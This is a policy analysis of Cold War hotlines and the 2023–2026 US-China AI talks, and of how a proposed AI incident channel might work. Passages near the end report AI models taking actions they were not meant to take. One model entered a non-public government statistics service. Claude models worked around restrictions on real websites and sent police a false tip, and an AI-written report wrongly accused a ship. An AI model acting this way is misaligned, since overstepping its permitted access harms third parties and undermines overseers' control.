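| 2017 | 1,172 | 1,035 |
| 2018 | 1,479 | 941 |
| 2019 | 1,514 | 854 |
| 2020 | 1,295 | 825 |
| 2021 | 1,027 | 677 |
| 2022 | 1,182 | 891 |

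Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 but sent more notifications under the New START treaty that year than the year before. It suspended the treaty in February 2023. In March its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said "all kinds of notifications" under the treaty would stop, according to the Jamaica Observer (2023). The United States kept sending its own until June in the hope that Russia would resume. By December, American officials expected Russia's total notifications after the suspension to be less than a tenth of the 2019 level, according to Hammer.

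Even so, Russia kept its centre staffed, answered the routine tests and gave notice of ballistic missile launches. Hammer quotes Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control official, calling this "one of the small positive signs". Someone would therefore probably answer in an emergency. But the centres no longer receive daily information about what the other side's forces are doing, and New START expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

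### Whether the channels reduced the risk

The clearest success of the risk reduction centres came on 11 September 2001. The United States was raising its forces to DEFCON 3, and the attack on the Pentagon had cut the usual military link to Moscow. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the American centre to tell the Russian defence ministry that the alert was "not directed at Russia". In 1973, American officials had left Moscow to worry about the same alert level. The two cases differed mainly in what the American government wanted Moscow to believe.

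Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast the 2001 message with an incident in 1995, when Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket. The scientists had notified Russia's foreign ministry, but the notice never reached the early warning crews. President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert and considered activating his nuclear briefcase. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached the right people. That seems likely, since the centre is inside the defence ministry, though a message could get lost there too.

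The same two analysts concede that there is little public evidence that the centres prevented accidental escalation. Gottemoeller was also the chief American negotiator of New START, so she is assessing a system that served her own treaty. The analysts suggest measuring how quickly messages move between agencies, which would test whether a centre does its job but not whether it reduces the risk of war.

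Comparing crises with and without hotlines would not settle whether hotlines help. Governments use them in their worst crises, so they could look dangerous, much as hospitals do if one only counts deaths. Researchers also rarely see secret messages, and successes may leave no record.

Fast communication can arguably do harm. In 1962 Kennedy answered Khrushchev's milder letter and largely set aside his tougher broadcast. On a fast private line, Khrushchev might have insisted on the tougher terms. Miller adds that a leader using a hotline can bypass most of the government, including people who know facts the leader lacks. A message can also arrive intact and still not persuade, as Johnson found with his assurances about Israel. *Close Calls* (Taylor and Bean, 2022) finds that official accounts of nuclear hotlines rest on several competing ideas of what communication is. An engineer could count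 Johnson's message as a success because Kosygin received it, but a diplomat would not, because Kosygin did not believe it.

Laboratory evidence is suggestive at best. In a 1962 experiment, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss had pairs of players run rival trucking companies whose shortest routes shared a one-lane road. Pairs did worst when both players had a gate that could block the other. An intercom did not help them, and they seldom used it. Requiring players to talk helped pairs in which only one player had a gate, but not pairs in which both did. In a 1966 follow-up, talking helped more when the experimenters coached players to propose fair terms. The players won and lost only imaginary money, and presidents have far more at stake, but the results count against the idea that a working line of communication is enough.

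Scenario exercises are better at finding weak points than at measuring benefits. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) drew on a workshop in which participants worked through nuclear crises where communications failed. The participants proposed CATALINK, a sturdier system with its own devices and network. The workshop could not show how often leaders would use such a system or believe what they read on it.

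The record suggests that a channel can correct a specific misunderstanding when the sender knows about it and wants to correct it. There is much less reason to think that a channel restrains a government that is deliberately threatening the other.

### A shared scare and rough parity

The Cuban missile crisis frightened both superpowers, which is why an idea that failed in 1958 became an agreement within months. The United States and China have had no comparable nuclear crisis, nor have they shared a disaster involving AI. The 2001 aircraft collision caused a serious diplomatic dispute, but neither government believed it was hours from nuclear war.

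A shared scare may matter more for using an agreement than for signing one. Washington and Beijing agreed on an AI incident channel in September 2026 without having had such a scare. The US-Soviet naval agreement of 1972 also came from a long series of smaller incidents, so governments can learn from modest accidents if both sides admit that they happened. After the Cuban missile crisis, though, neither superpower needed to persuade the other that the danger was real, whereas American and Chinese officials might still disagree about whether an AI incident was dangerous.

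Crisis communication depends less on parity than people often assume. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, when the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads. Rough equality mattered more for treaties that set limits and required detailed notifications. Under New START, one such treaty, the United States had 1,515 deployed warheads in 2022 and Russia had 1,474, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*.

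China has a little over 600 warheads, roughly three times as many as six years earlier, according to *China’s SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification* (Rodgers, Lin and Li, 2026). Liang reports that China refuses to join disarmament negotiations at this stage and says the United States and Russia should cut first. This refusal is a serious obstacle to a treaty like New START, but a much smaller one to a warning about an accident.

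A gap in AI capability could discourage reporting in a different way. The government with the stronger models might fear that a detailed warning would reveal their capabilities to its rival, while the weaker side might fear that admitting an accident would make it look further behind.

### Weapons that governments own and can see

The missiles covered by New START belonged to governments, stood in known places and changed slowly. The United States and Russia continuously notified each other of individual missiles and bombers entering or leaving service, according to the Russian International Affairs Council. A similar notification system would be much harder to build for AI. Private companies own most of the leading models, and an engineer can copy a model without moving anything a satellite could photograph. Officials also cannot report an accident until the company involved tells them about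 it.

The accidents agreement is a closer precedent for AI than New START because it required each government to report accidents without disclosing how many weapons it owned. An AI agreement could likewise require accident reports without a count of models or chips, although companies would have to report accidents quickly.

Missile launches are also hard to hide. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, so a government notified of a test can check whether the launch matches the notice. Even so, China has been reluctant to give the United States much warning. On 6 July 2026 it fired a submarine-launched missile about 7,300 kilometres into the South Pacific. It gave the United States and Japan only a few hours' notice and Australia about 23 hours, according to Rodgers and colleagues.

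In August the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice before missile tests (Liang, *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*, 2026). Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the appeal (RT, *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет*, 2026). Yet Russia and China agreed in 2009 to give each other 24 hours' notice. China has also exchanged military data with Russia and three Central Asian states under agreements from the 1990s, so it can run a routine notification system when it trusts the partner or sees a benefit.

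An AI incident might leave no evidence that the other government could check. If Washington told Beijing that an American system had broken into a Chinese network by accident, Chinese investigators would see only the intrusion and would have to take the word "accident" largely on trust. A false notice would also be less likely to be exposed than a false launch notice, which makes an honest one harder to believe.

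### People who do the same job

American and Soviet naval officers sailed similar ships, feared the same kinds of collision and could agree from a photograph that a captain had come too close. Both navies also operated around the world, so each could expect to benefit from the rules.

The US and Chinese militaries also have professional counterparts, and their maritime safety talks resemble the US-Soviet naval reviews. But most of their risky encounters take place near China, where Beijing objects to the American presence itself. The better Soviet parallel is the 1988 dispute off Crimea, which safety rules did not settle because the two governments disagreed about whether American warships had the right to sail there.

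The people who best understand an AI incident may be engineers at a company, while the official who answers the phone may be a diplomat or an intelligence officer. American and Chinese engineers could probably discuss a malfunction as easily as two captains could discuss a collision. But the engineers do not speak for their governments, and each side may suspect the other of seeking commercial secrets.

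### What carries over to China and AI

Routine use is the part of the US-Soviet model that transfers most easily. Frequent tests keep equipment working and trained people on duty, and they don't require parity or the ability to count weapons. The US-Russian line kept running through the war in Ukraine partly because neither side concedes anything by sending a test message. If officials use a channel only in emergencies, they get no practice with it and every call becomes a political event.

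Agreed formats could also reduce delay on the Chinese side. If negotiators have already settled what a first notice contains, a duty officer can send it without drafting a national position. But Gottemoeller and Zhukov point out that Beijing is not used to routine communication without constant supervision from above. The format would save time only if Chinese leaders delegated some authority, and the agreements with Russia suggest that they can do so for narrow technical notices.

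The Norwegian rocket incident shows that a government can receive a notice and still act in ignorance if the notice goes to the wrong ministry. This problem may be worse for AI, since a single incident could involve diplomats, cyber defenders, the armed forces and a private laboratory.

Channels that start with a narrow subject can add others later. The centres began with nuclear weapons, later handled notices about conventional and chemical arms, and added cyber notifications between the United States and Russia in 2013. The American centre used a European cyber arrangement for the first time to share information about the SolarWinds hacking campaign in 2020. It now exchanges messages with more than 50 countries and has been testing machine translation in case it needs more languages, according to Hammer.

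Beijing may find such a centre easier to accept than a leaders' hotline. In a 2023 paper on nuclear risks, China called for "the precedence of crisis prevention over crisis control" and criticised countries that create crises and then ask others to help reduce the danger. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the centres fit this principle because most of their work takes place before any crisis. Chinese officials could still object that regular notices make American military activity look acceptable. They would have less reason to say this of a notice about an AI accident, because neither government would defend the accident as a right.

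## The official US-China talks on AI from 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, the US and Chinese governments first promised to discuss AI risks, but they took almost three more years to agree that either side should be able to warn the other about an AI incident. In between, their officials held only a single one-day meeting devoted to AI.

### The promise at Woodside

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping promised government talks on AI at their Woodside summit on 15 November 2023. According to the American summary, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety "through U.S.-China government talks". The Chinese summary listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI among the things they had agreed to set up. A dialogue normally has more than one round, but a single meeting would have satisfied the American wording.

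Before the summit, the South China Morning Post reported that the presidents would also pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and out of the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge at Woodside, and their statement on nuclear weapons a year later was narrower.

Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi restarted the wider dialogue in Vienna in 2023. In January 2024, they agreed in Bangkok to hold the first AI talks that spring.

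### One day in Geneva

The meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the White House National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which also included officials from China's state planning agency.

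Before the meeting, American officials said they were not seeking specific results and would not discuss joint research. They also said they would not negotiate over American controls on technology exports, which mattered a great deal to Beijing.

Each government then published its own summary. American officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Neither government announced a date for a second round, and none took place in Biden's remaining eight months in office.

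Later accounts of why the talks stalled disagree about who attended. In a Brookings account, American technical experts faced Chinese diplomats, but in one from the Asia Society, a New York organisation that works on relations with Asia, both governments sent generalists.

Public information about the delegation leaders fits both accounts to some extent. Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy full time, whereas Yang was responsible for a region and handled everything from trade to consular disputes. But neither American was an engineer who built AI systems. They might seem like experts compared with Yang but generalists compared with the staff of an AI laboratory. Knowing who else was in the delegations would settle the question, but the public summaries mostly name agencies, not individuals.

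The two accounts imply different remedies. Washington could repeat its own approach and press Beijing for a better delegation if only China sent the wrong people, but it would also have to change whom it sends if both governments did.

Better experts might not have been enough, though. An engineer in Geneva could have explained how a model fails, but could not have promised to report a failure or lift an export control. The Chinese side had little reason to be open about its laboratories while the United States was trying to limit the chips they could buy. The Brookings and Asia Society explanations are both about staffing, but a dispute over the agenda could have stopped the talks even if both governments had staffed them well. With only one meeting as evidence, we can't tell how much each problem contributed.

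### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi reached their most specific agreement on AI in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the statement, so readers don't have to rely on one side's account.

The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to join them. China has now done so in a joint statement with Washington, but Russia has not.

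The commitment covers only the final decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the software that advises the person who decides. If a president ordered a strike because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles, the order would still comply, because a human had made the decision. Stanislav Petrov faced this kind of problem during the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when he had to judge whether to trust his equipment. The presidents also arranged no way to check compliance, which would probably have required opening their command systems to each other's inspectors.

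The promise probably required little change from either government, because neither had announced any plan to let a machine make the decision. It may be most useful as a starting point for officials who later want to discuss AI in early warning systems, since both presidents have already accepted its wording.

The presidents reached the Lima agreement without a second round of the Geneva talks on AI, and the talks made no further progress before Biden left office nine weeks later.

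### The lapse in 2025

The two governments held no dedicated AI talks in Donald Trump's first year back in office. Officials had not set a date for a follow-up to the Geneva meeting, and Chhabra left with the Biden administration. In the spring of 2025, the two governments focused mostly on tariffs.

The two governments also presented AI to the world in different ways. On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. Three days later, in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither initiative included talks between Washington and Beijing, although governments can compete and talk at the same time, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over missiles.

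AI came up when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. According to the Chinese summary, Xi said the two countries had good prospects for cooperating on AI, and on fighting money laundering, telephone fraud and infectious disease. The presidents did not revive the Geneva talks. Trump said he would visit China the following April, but the trip took place in May.

### Claude Mythos and the Beijing summit

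In April 2026 officials in several countries became alarmed by Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model from the American company Anthropic that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. That month it became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

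Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent treated this as a danger to the financial system. His department was working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they repaired their software, and planned to do the same with smaller banks, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Bessent expected Google and OpenAI to make similar "step function" gains.

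On 14 May, the month of the Beijing summit, he told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are gonna start talking", according to a news report reposted on a blog (Awesome Capital's *Bessent*, 2026). He said they would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". By this account, the summit's result on AI was a plan to talk, with the details still to come.

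Mythos probably helped to bring AI back onto the agenda. Officials had discussed one of AI's dangers in general terms, and Mythos made it easy to explain to a bank or a president. Criminals with such a model could attack Chinese banks as easily as American ones. The model can't have caused the summit, however, because Trump had announced the visit six months earlier. Xi had also named AI as a subject for cooperation before Mythos appeared.

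Bessent gave a different explanation. He said the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" on AI because the United States was ahead, and that he doubted there would be any if China were leading. The American lead may have made Washington more willing to talk, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because most people in the industry also thought the United States was ahead in May 2024, when the Geneva talks led to no second round.

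He also told CNBC that the US would put its own practices and values into its approach and then "roll those out to the world". A Chinese official would be very unlikely to agree to talks on that basis, and the agreements that followed in September use more neutral language. Their passages on AI also don't mention non-state actors. Between May and September, the stated purpose of the talks changed from keeping models away from criminals to discussing the risks and benefits of AI in general.

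### A first exchange at the trade talks

Officials began the new AI talks at the trade negotiations in New York, the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Bessent focused on creating the incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

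The first round of what became the AI Dialogue probably took place that weekend. A few days later, both governments announced when the "next" exchange or round would be held, which implies they thought one had already happened.

The trade teams had an advantage over the Geneva delegations because they met often, knew each other and reported to people close to the presidents. They could turn a vague plan into an agreed sentence within a week. But most of them specialized in tariffs and investment, so the New York talks did not obviously have more technical experts than the Geneva talks, which may have had too few.

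Putting AI under the trade talks also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. The two governments have extended their tariff truce only until 10 January 2027 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If the truce collapsed, one government might suspend the AI talks to penalize the other.

### Two accounts of the Washington agreement

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on the Friday evening, and China published its version about six hours later. The American wording on AI, as quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is very close but not identical to the Chinese wording in Xinhua's report.

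| Point | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agreed to establish" it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | "In November" |
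| Incidents | Agreed to establish a channel for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish a channel for "AI-related incidents" |
| Change of term from AI to SI | The leaders agreed to it | No mention |

The most visible difference is the name. Trump had told the United Nations that week that American government documents would call the technology "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, to mean a system far better than people at almost every intellectual task. Trump was renaming the whole field, so the American text presumably covers today's models too. But an official who knew only the older meaning might think an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident".

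It is doubtful that Xi agreed to the new name. The White House announced that he had, and many news organisations repeated the claim. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), for example, reported his agreement as fact. But Trump himself wrote on social media only that Xi "seemed to like" the term (Al Jazeera, *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi*, 2026), and China's foreign ministry called the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

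China's account of the Shenzhen meeting in November supports the same conclusion. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Xi speaks of artificial intelligence, while Trump lists "super intelligence", translated literally, as a field for cooperation alongside farm goods and energy. Beijing seems willing to quote the American term without adopting it. The shorter English version omits Trump's remark.

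The two dates could matter more in practice. A meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese, and a meeting in mid-November would have fit both on any ordinary reading.

The small difference between "established" and "agreed to establish" affects how to count the dialogue. It existed from September under the American wording, but officials still had to set it up under the Chinese wording. Both governments described the incident channel as something they had agreed to create.

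Neither text commits either government to limiting what its companies build, testing models in a particular way or reporting any specific kind of accident. Neither president wanted to slow development, and Al Jazeera reports that both had rejected calls from within the American technology industry to do so. The two governments took only days to settle the wording, perhaps because it is much easier to agree to exchange views than to agree to a limit.

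The two governments also attach different importance to the dialogue. On 28 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework to govern AI worldwide. Spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep up exchanges with the US but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

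### What Bessent added before Shenzhen

Bessent described a fuller agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping them subject to human judgement. He also spoke of a direct channel for promptly reporting serious incidents, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

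Both governments had published the plan for a channel, but the testing exchange, the word "promptly" and the limit to "serious" incidents came from Bessent. EconoTimes found no such work areas in China's public summary. Bessent had led the negotiation, but he was describing what Washington expected from talks that had not taken place. Chinese officials could later say, without breaking any published promise, that they had never agreed to discuss testing.

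The speech was also a chance for Bessent to defend the talks to an American audience. He said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Ng, Trump's opening remarks covered shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, Iran's nuclear programme and purchases from American farmers. The two leaders can have discussed AI for only a small part of the hour.

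In China's account, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure it always remains under human control. The Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, also means "security", so it could cover deliberate attacks as well as accidents. Xinhua presents the call for coordination on AI as Xi's view, and the only agreement it reports between the two sides is on the action plan for "strategic stability". It mentions neither the AI Dialogue nor the incident channel.

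Trump publicly warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Both positions are compatible with an incident channel, since a government can report accidents without regulating its companies more strictly. They would be much harder to reconcile if the dialogue moved on to common rules.

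The old dispute over chips also continued. On the day of the meeting, an American rule took effect that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials had complained about American technology restrictions. This time, Xi called for more communication on AI despite the restrictions, though that doesn't show that working-level talks would survive a long argument about them.

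A day later, on 20 November, Bessent made the most ambitious claim about the meeting. According to AsiaOne, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If both governments confirmed this, it would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "control", the word used in Lima, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

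Officials would also have to define the principle before any commander could follow it. Some warships carry guns that can detect and shoot at an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. A person decides to switch the system on but may not approve each shot. Officials would have to decide whether that counts as human involvement.

China's account does not confirm Bessent's claim. Xi's sentence about human control is broad enough to include the armed forces, but the Chinese text does not mention them. Bessent may have been reporting a remark that Xi agreed with, or an understanding that the two sides had not yet put into words. Until Beijing publishes something similar, the claim is weaker evidence of a Chinese commitment than the Lima statement.

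### Whether the dialogue has met and the channel is open

No separate November round of the AI Dialogue seems to have taken place. On 17 November EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date for one, and neither appears to have announced a meeting since.

The lack of any announcement suggests that the two governments had not kept the promise made by both presidents, since officials would have had good reason to announce it if they had. The governments publicised other meetings that month, including the military talks on crisis communication and on safety at sea and in the air. The new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced this six days later. Without these other announcements, the silence would be weak evidence, because officials sometimes meet without telling reporters.

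The governments may instead have counted the Shenzhen summit as the next exchange. Yonhap interpreted the American text this way in September, and Bessent said before the trip that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. If so, the governments met their deadline, but only through a conversation between presidents who also had to discuss Iran, farm goods and Taiwan. Xinhua's incomplete list of Chinese participants included senior political, diplomatic and economic figures but no AI specialists.

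Xi seems to have seen the problem. In the Chinese text, but not the English one, he says that diplomacy between the presidents is irreplaceable and that communication between their teams must keep up.

The incident channel is probably not running yet. In November, Bessent described it as something the two sides were still setting up, and neither government has announced that it is open. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. Almost two months later, EconoTimes found that this was still unclear, as was who would staff the channel. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, American officials would have no published rule for deciding whether to report it.

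The delay is not unusual in itself. The US-Soviet hotline opened 71 days after the two governments signed the 1963 memorandum creating it, and about as much time had passed between Xi's visit to Washington and early December. But each government has published only one sentence about the AI incident channel, while the 1963 memorandum had an annex specifying the cable route, the equipment and the backup circuit.

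## How an AI incident channel would work

The US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to create an AI incident channel, but they have not published a procedure for using it. Any procedure would have to involve roughly the same steps. A company notices that its model has done something it should not have and tells its own government. Officials decide whether the event is serious enough to report, then write and send a notice. The other government judges whether the notice is true and replies, and the two sides may review the case later.

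Each of these steps depends on someone choosing to take it. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the channel as a voluntary confidence-building measure because it has no means of enforcement or verification.

An AI accident mistaken for an attack could be very dangerous. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) points out that AI agents could break into military or nuclear command networks as well as civilian ones. The 2022 American nuclear policy also leaves room for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. In a less extreme, hypothetical case, an American company is testing a new model when the model breaks into a Chinese health ministry's statistics system.

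### Noticing the incident

A similar incident has already affected an American ally. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The case was in the news by late September, about three months later.

In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended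 live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

A two-month delay did little harm in Philadelphia, but in the health ministry case, Chinese investigators might find the intrusion within days and blame the US government long before the company knew anything had happened.

Both companies were running their own models, so they had records to search. A developer has fewer records when a customer runs the model, and may have none when someone downloads a published model and runs it on private machines.

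If a Chinese victim noticed an incident first, Chinese officials would want to ask the US government whether an American model was responsible, but Bessent has described only a way for each government to notify the other about its own models. The governments have not said whether either may use the channel to ask questions, or whether the other would have to answer.

Bessent's description also leaves out models from other countries. A 2024 proposal in Lawfare describes a scenario in which China learns of a third country's AI system that is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China might want to call Washington at once, even though neither government is responsible for the system.

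### Telling the government

A government cannot pass on what its companies have not told it. According to Al-Sayed, the US government only encourages companies to share their models with it, and some recent break-ins became known only because the companies themselves reported them.

A company has reasons to delay reporting an incident. Its engineers may not be sure what happened, and its lawyers may not want to admit in writing that its software broke into a foreign government's computers. The company might also hesitate to tell Washington if it expects Washington to tell Beijing. Bessent wants "rapid warnings" (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026), but the governments have not said whether companies must report incidents or how quickly.

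The US-Soviet nuclear risk reduction centres did not have this problem, because each government owned the missiles it reported on. Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that copying the centres for AI would be pointless unless governments regulate the companies. Al-Sayed also worries that a channel between states would draw attention away from the developers responsible for the failures.

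In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries. But they expect a channel to take time to negotiate, and think waiting for mature reporting systems could take too long. They note that China's 2025 emergency response plan puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The plan gives Chinese officials a reason to collect reports, though it doesn't show that Chinese companies are sending them.

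### Deciding whether the incident counts

The White House's September text does not define "incident". American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan.

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident more narrowly, as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a gradual loss of performance. The definition works well for disasters, but it would probably also exclude the break-in at the health ministry, where nobody is hurt and nothing stops working. Chinese investigators could still mistake the break-in for American espionage.

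Christopher LaRoche's article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, uses Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. It argues that the United States and China still have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants a notice, and no common understanding of how to respond to one. Either side could therefore misread a technical event as an attack.

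LaRoche's concern suggests another test for sending a notice, which is whether the other government could mistake the event for an attack. This test would cover some incidents that a test based on damage would miss.

Another case from 2026 shows how much the choice of test matters. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) retells a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model in the spring to produce an intelligence report. It wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle's claim that this almost started a war depends on a guess about how China would have responded, but boarding the ship would certainly have caused a crisis.

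The table shows how the three tests apply to the real cases, as if the first two had happened on Chinese government websites. No official has published answers, so these are judgements.

| Incident | Is it a threat to national security? | Does it endanger life or property and need a large response? | Could it look like an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model enters non-public parts of a government statistics service | Arguably | No | Yes |
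| A model sends the police a false tip | No | No | Unlikely |
| An AI-written report falsely accuses a ship | Yes | Only if forces act on it | Only if forces act on it |

The ship case also shows a limit of any threshold. The American command could not have reported an incident until someone found the error. If someone found it before the ship was in danger, the command had little reason to tell Beijing about the near miss.

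Beijing and Washington may also disagree about what counts as a serious incident. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to the regime and the Communist Party as well as to international security. If an American model spread political rumours in Chinese, Beijing might expect Washington to report it, while American officials might not consider it an incident.

Careful drafting may not be enough to fix this. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding when to escalate an AI incident and tested them on ten incidents, ranging from cyber security to psychological harm. They found design patterns that cause such criteria to systematically miss incidents. The sample is small and two governments would write different rules, but the result is still a good reason to test a threshold on past incidents before relying on it.

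A threshold that is too low would cause false alarms. If Washington warned that an American model might have entered a Chinese power company's network, engineers might disconnect equipment as a precaution and cut off electricity to thousands of people. After two or three mistaken warnings, they might ignore the next one. AI tools could cause more false alarms if officials use them to look for incidents. The report about the ship came from an AI tool, so a person should check the underlying evidence before any urgent notice goes out.

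Recipients need to be able to tell which notices are urgent, and this matters more than how many they receive. The nuclear risk reduction centres mainly handle routine notices about arms control agreements. Elmgren and Koh want the AI channel to carry regular non-emergency exchanges too. They propose three tiers of use but have not yet set them out in detail.

### Writing a notice without giving away secrets

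The first notice in the health ministry case could be a short message covering whose model was involved, when the intrusion began, which system the model had entered, whether it was still active and whom to contact. Elmgren and Koh suggest building a standard form from existing work, such as the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents.

They would limit the channel to factual, technical information and exclude disputes about attribution. That will be difficult because Chinese officials will mainly want to know who broke in and whether it was deliberate. Telling them that an American company's model did it by accident is a statement about attribution, even if both governments prefer not to call it one.

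Critics also fear that notices would leak secrets. A full account of the break-in could show how capable an unreleased model is. It could also reveal a flaw in software that American hospitals use, and Chinese intelligence might exploit the flaw before anyone fixed it. Elmgren and Koh want the channel to cover the theft of models by criminals, which is an even harder case because telling Beijing that someone had stolen a powerful American model would give China's intelligence services a reason to look for a copy.

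Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. In the health ministry case, American officials could identify the affected server and the times of the intrusion without explaining how the model got in. The ministry could then disconnect the server but might not be able to prevent another intrusion by the same route, so Chinese officials would soon ask for more information.

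Several American agencies would probably want to read a draft notice, each with different information to protect, and their review could easily take a day. The two governments have not said what a first notice must contain or who can approve it.

### Getting it to someone who can act on it

The recipient first has to know that the notice is genuine. A criminal group that had broken into a Chinese bank could forge an American message saying that the intrusion was an accident and already over, so that the bank's defenders would relax. The governments could authenticate messages with digital keys exchanged beforehand and a call to a known number, although these checks would not show whether a message was true. The link should also run on separate equipment, since the incident might affect ordinary networks.

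How quickly the channel works would depend on who staffs it, which the governments have not publicly settled. Elmgren and Koh report that a call on the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice, and that existing lines are not staffed by people who can assess an AI incident. One of their options is for the two foreign ministries to run the channel with help from technical agencies. Someone would have to be on duty at all hours, because evening in California is the next morning in Beijing.

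China may also choose not to answer a call. In April 1998, the two foreign ministers said a new presidential telephone link would help leaders communicate "rapidly, directly and candidly", according to War on the Rocks. Elmgren and Koh say that calls on that line went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the aircraft collision in 2001. Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times, and in 1983 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises".

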